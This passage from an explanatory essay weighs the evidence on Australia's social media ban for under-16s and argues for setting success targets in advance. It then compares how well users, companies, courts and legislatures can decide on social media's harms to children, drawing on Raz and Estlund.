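Whether it works as a defence depends on what one is judging. The figures provide almost no evidence about whether children are better off without accounts, because so many kept theirs. They do provide a good deal of evidence about the law as parliament wrote it, which relied on companies to remove their own users. A law that would work if everyone obeyed it can still be a bad law if there was good reason to expect that they wouldn't. The government has since announced plans to double the penalties and give the regulator stronger powers to demand information, according to NPR's *Study finds Australia's social media ban for children has barely affected access*.

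### Choosing the aim beforehand

With this many measures, both sides can find a number that supports their view after the results are in. In the *BMJ* study, for example, daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Subtracting one change from the other gives an apparent effect of about 17 percentage points in the law's favour. Using the 12- and 13-year-olds instead, whose daily use barely changed, gives roughly 10.

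Barnes and colleagues didn't make either of these comparisons their main result, because they had published their analysis plan before collecting the follow-up data and so couldn't choose a test to suit the results. They had also predicted that use would fall among under-16s and stay stable among older adolescents, which the results could have proved wrong. The study was too small to show much either way.

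The regulator also set out its aims in advance. It would examine whether children kept their accounts, what else they did online and offline, and their well-being, family life, and social attitudes. It published an explanation of how the law is supposed to work, in which platforms remove accounts, children then spend less time on the platforms, and their health improves later. This is useful because it shows which step has failed so far. But the five aims are topics to study, without targets for how far use has to fall, or by when, for the law to count as a success.

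Without a target, a supporter can always ask for more time. Sometimes that is reasonable, and Barnes and colleagues think the full effects may not be evident for a decade. But waiting ten years to judge the law would also delay any correction. Parliament could have said, for example, that it would reconsider the law unless fewer than 15% of children under 16 had accounts by the end of 2027. People could still have argued that accounts were the wrong thing to count, or that 15% was too high, but they would have done so before they knew which answer would suit them.

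### Who should decide?

The jury and the parliament had legal authority to decide, but that does not settle whether they should have it. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, who should have authority depends on what is being decided. Facebook's engineers are probably better than most users at recognising a fraudulent link, but they could not know whether Eric Meyer wanted to see his daughter's photograph.

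David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right about what someone ought to do doesn't make you their boss. A doctor may know what you should eat and still have no right to force you to eat it. If Estlund is right, a case for giving a decision to anyone has to show more than that they would decide well.

The case for letting users decide is the strongest on this point, because it is their time and attention, and they know things about their own lives that nobody else does. But some of what they choose affects other people, and no single user can escape a platform that everyone else has joined. Choice is also a weak justification when the user is a child, as Kaley was when she started watching YouTube at 6.

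Companies have the best information and the most precise tools. They can test a change on a small group, give different feeds to different people and undo a mistake within a day, which no court or parliament can do. But they are judging their own products. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to doubt any evidence that its product takes too much of it, and outsiders usually can't check its conclusions because the company holds the data.

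A court can overcome that secrecy by making executives answer questions under oath and hand over documents, even when the case is brought by one person against a company worth more than a trillion dollars. But it usually acts after the harm has happened, and it hears mainly from the two sides. Nobody in Kaley's trial had the job of speaking for teenagers who enjoy Instagram. A company can also pay to settle. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) observes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view.

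Settlements can change a product for millions of people without a verdict. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to alter how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. According to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026), part of the deal depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limiting daily screen time. That condition makes sense if teenagers would otherwise switch apps. Lawyers and officials worked out the terms, and no jury decided whether teenagers would be better off under them.

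A legislature can act before anyone is hurt, hear from everyone affected and set one rule for all the companies. It is the only one of the four that can solve a collective problem directly, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result. But its rules are blunt. Australia's law treats a lonely 15-year-old whose friends are all online the same as one whom Instagram is making ill, and neither can vote. A government that can regulate feeds might also be tempted to favour posts that help it stay in power, although a minimum age gives it much less opportunity to do so than a ranking rule would.

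Courts and legislatures can correct each other to some extent. Legal challenges to Australia's age limit were due for hearings in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). In the United States, legislators could rewrite Section 230 if they disliked how juries applied it. The two also differ in how they learn from their mistakes. The appeal court in Kaley's case will mostly consider whether the trial followed the law, and nobody will check whether the verdict made other children safer. Australia requires an independent review within two years of its law taking effect, and the regulator plans to survey the same families again at the end of 2027.
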